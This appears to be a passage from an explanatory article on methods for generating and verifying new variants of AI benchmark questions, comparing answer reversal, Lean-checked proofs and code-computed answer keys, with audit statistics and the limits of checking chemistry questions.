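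Zhao and colleagues therefore have a model try each reversed question. If the model does not return the hidden number, the software discards the question and tries again. The model can also report that the question leaks its answer or has several answers. This check resembles repeated arbitration with *K* = 1, except that the expected answer comes from the seed and not from a model. A model is also much less likely to guess a hidden number than to guess the right one of four options.

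The method produced usable questions for 93% to 100% of the seeds, depending on the benchmark, including 28 of 30 for each year of AIME. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their checking model may reject sound questions that are too hard for it, so some of the selection effect remains. They report no human audit, and at least one of their examples needs one. The answer key for that example is −1. The tested model rejected −1 on the grounds that a number of feet cannot be negative, then gave the seed's answer, 20. They interpret this as a sign of memorisation, but the reversed question may also have been unrealistic.

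Reversal can work for some science questions, because it doesn't require numbers. The octyne seed gives a starting compound and a product and asks for the reagent. A variant could instead ask which alkyne gives *trans*-4-octene with sodium in liquid ammonia, and the answer would be 4-octyne. The variant has to specify an alkyne because 3,5-octadiene might also fit if it asked for any hydrocarbon, since sodium in ammonia reduces some compounds with two neighbouring double bonds. A chemist would still have to check that the answer is unique, but wouldn't have to check what sodium does to 4-octyne, because the seed's experts have already settled that.

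### Answers from machine-checked proofs

A stronger guarantee is possible when a computer can check a proof of the answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, use Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can verify every step. Their method has five stages:

1. A model rewrites the seed without solving it, and the software screens out unclear or impossible questions.
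2. A second model translates the new question into a Lean statement.
3. A checking model compares the statement with the question three times, and must find them consistent each time.
4. A prover, which is a model trained to write proofs, makes up to three attempts, and Lean checks each proof.
5. A model copies the answer from the proof without doing any further calculation, and another check confirms that it is the quantity the question asked for.

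In one example, a student buys four sketchbooks of 80 sheets each for $16, and the solver must find the cost per sheet in cents. The Lean statement is (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5, and the proof confirms it. Lean guarantees the arithmetic but not that the statement matches the English, which the third stage checks. For instance, a translation that omitted rounding up to a whole number of items could have a valid proof and a wrong answer key.

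Zhou and colleagues state that this comparison only screens for mismatches. It is also weaker than three independent votes would be, because they set the temperature to zero. The three replies will be nearly identical, so if the model misses a mismatch once, it will probably miss it all three times. This one stage therefore still has the weakness of repeated arbitration.

Human auditors nonetheless found no faults in the 600 surviving questions they checked, which puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the fault rate if the sample is representative. They also checked 600 questions from each of three older rewriting methods and agreed with the automatic verdict every time. Perfect agreement is unusual when some of the judgments concern ambiguity, so the bound may be slightly too low.

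VarBench, one of the older methods, shows that computing answers with code does not guarantee correct answer keys. Like Cheng and colleagues' method, it replaces numbers with variables and computes new answers with a function. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, only 87.4% of the answer keys were correct, compared with 80.0% and 81.2% for two methods in which a model rewrites the text.

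| Variants | Audited by people | Faulty | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, same method of solution | 209 | 0 | 1.4%, or 2.0% by family |
| Cheng and colleagues, harder versions before repair | 2,299 | 566 | Observed rate 24.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | None reported | Unknown | None |
| GPQA variants after arbitration | None reported | Unknown | None |

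Zhou and colleagues' method loses many hard questions in exchange for this reliability. It succeeded for 88.3% of the GSM8K seeds and 59.2% of the MATH seeds. Within MATH, the rate fell from 92.2% at the easiest of five levels to 33.7% at the hardest, and none of 30 AIME problems from 2025 got through. A sound question is lost if the prover can't handle it, as happens with the evaluator in repeated arbitration, but a prover's failure can't let a wrong answer in.

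The zero on AIME came from one small prover with 8 billion parameters, and much stronger provers exist. More proof attempts also raised the success rate on MATH, from 50.2% with one attempt to 59.2% with three. A developer with a better prover could probably keep many more of the difficult questions.

### What remains out of reach

Better provers will not help much with the octyne question. Someone could write in Lean that sodium in liquid ammonia turns an internal alkyne into a *trans* alkene, and then prove that 3-hexyne gives *trans*-3-hexene. But the chemistry would be an assumption in the proof, so the answer key could be wrong even if the proof were valid.

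A programmer could also code this reaction as a rule that applies to any internal alkyne. One expert could check the rule, and the program could then label hundreds of variants, much as in mathematics. But a chemist has to list the exceptions to the rule, and may forget some. For example, if the generator picked a molecule that also contained a ketone, sodium in ammonia would reduce the ketone too, and the answer key would be incomplete. The approach is promising for common reactions with well-known limits, but poor for the unusual cases that make a graduate question hard.

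Checking the distractors is a separate problem. For a calculation question, code can confirm that no distractor equals the key. But to reject lithium as a distractor when the key is sodium, a program would need a complete list of reagents that can replace sodium, including any that its developers might not think of.

Questions about experiments are even harder to check with a program. Experts may disagree about which of four experiments would best separate two explanations, and a new result can change the answer key. The same applies to questions about the most likely mechanism of a reaction or the best interpretation of a spectrum with several possible causes.

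Some obstacles to checking answers with programs are only practical. In the first version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, programs are allowed to use only three standard Python libraries, for mathematics, fractions and random numbers. Chemistry questions would need software that can process molecules, and some physics problems need large simulations or slow symbolic calculations. A developer can provide these tools, but others will then find it harder to reproduce the answer keys.

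GPQA Diamond contains questions of both kinds, and Cheng and colleagues sent all of them through arbitration. A developer could first ask experts to sort the 198 seeds, then write programs for those that reduce to calculation and use reversal or expert-checked rules where they fit. The filter would handle only the rest. Reporting the two groups' scores separately would also help measure arbitration's effect, because a rise only among the arbitrated variants would suggest that the filter caused it.
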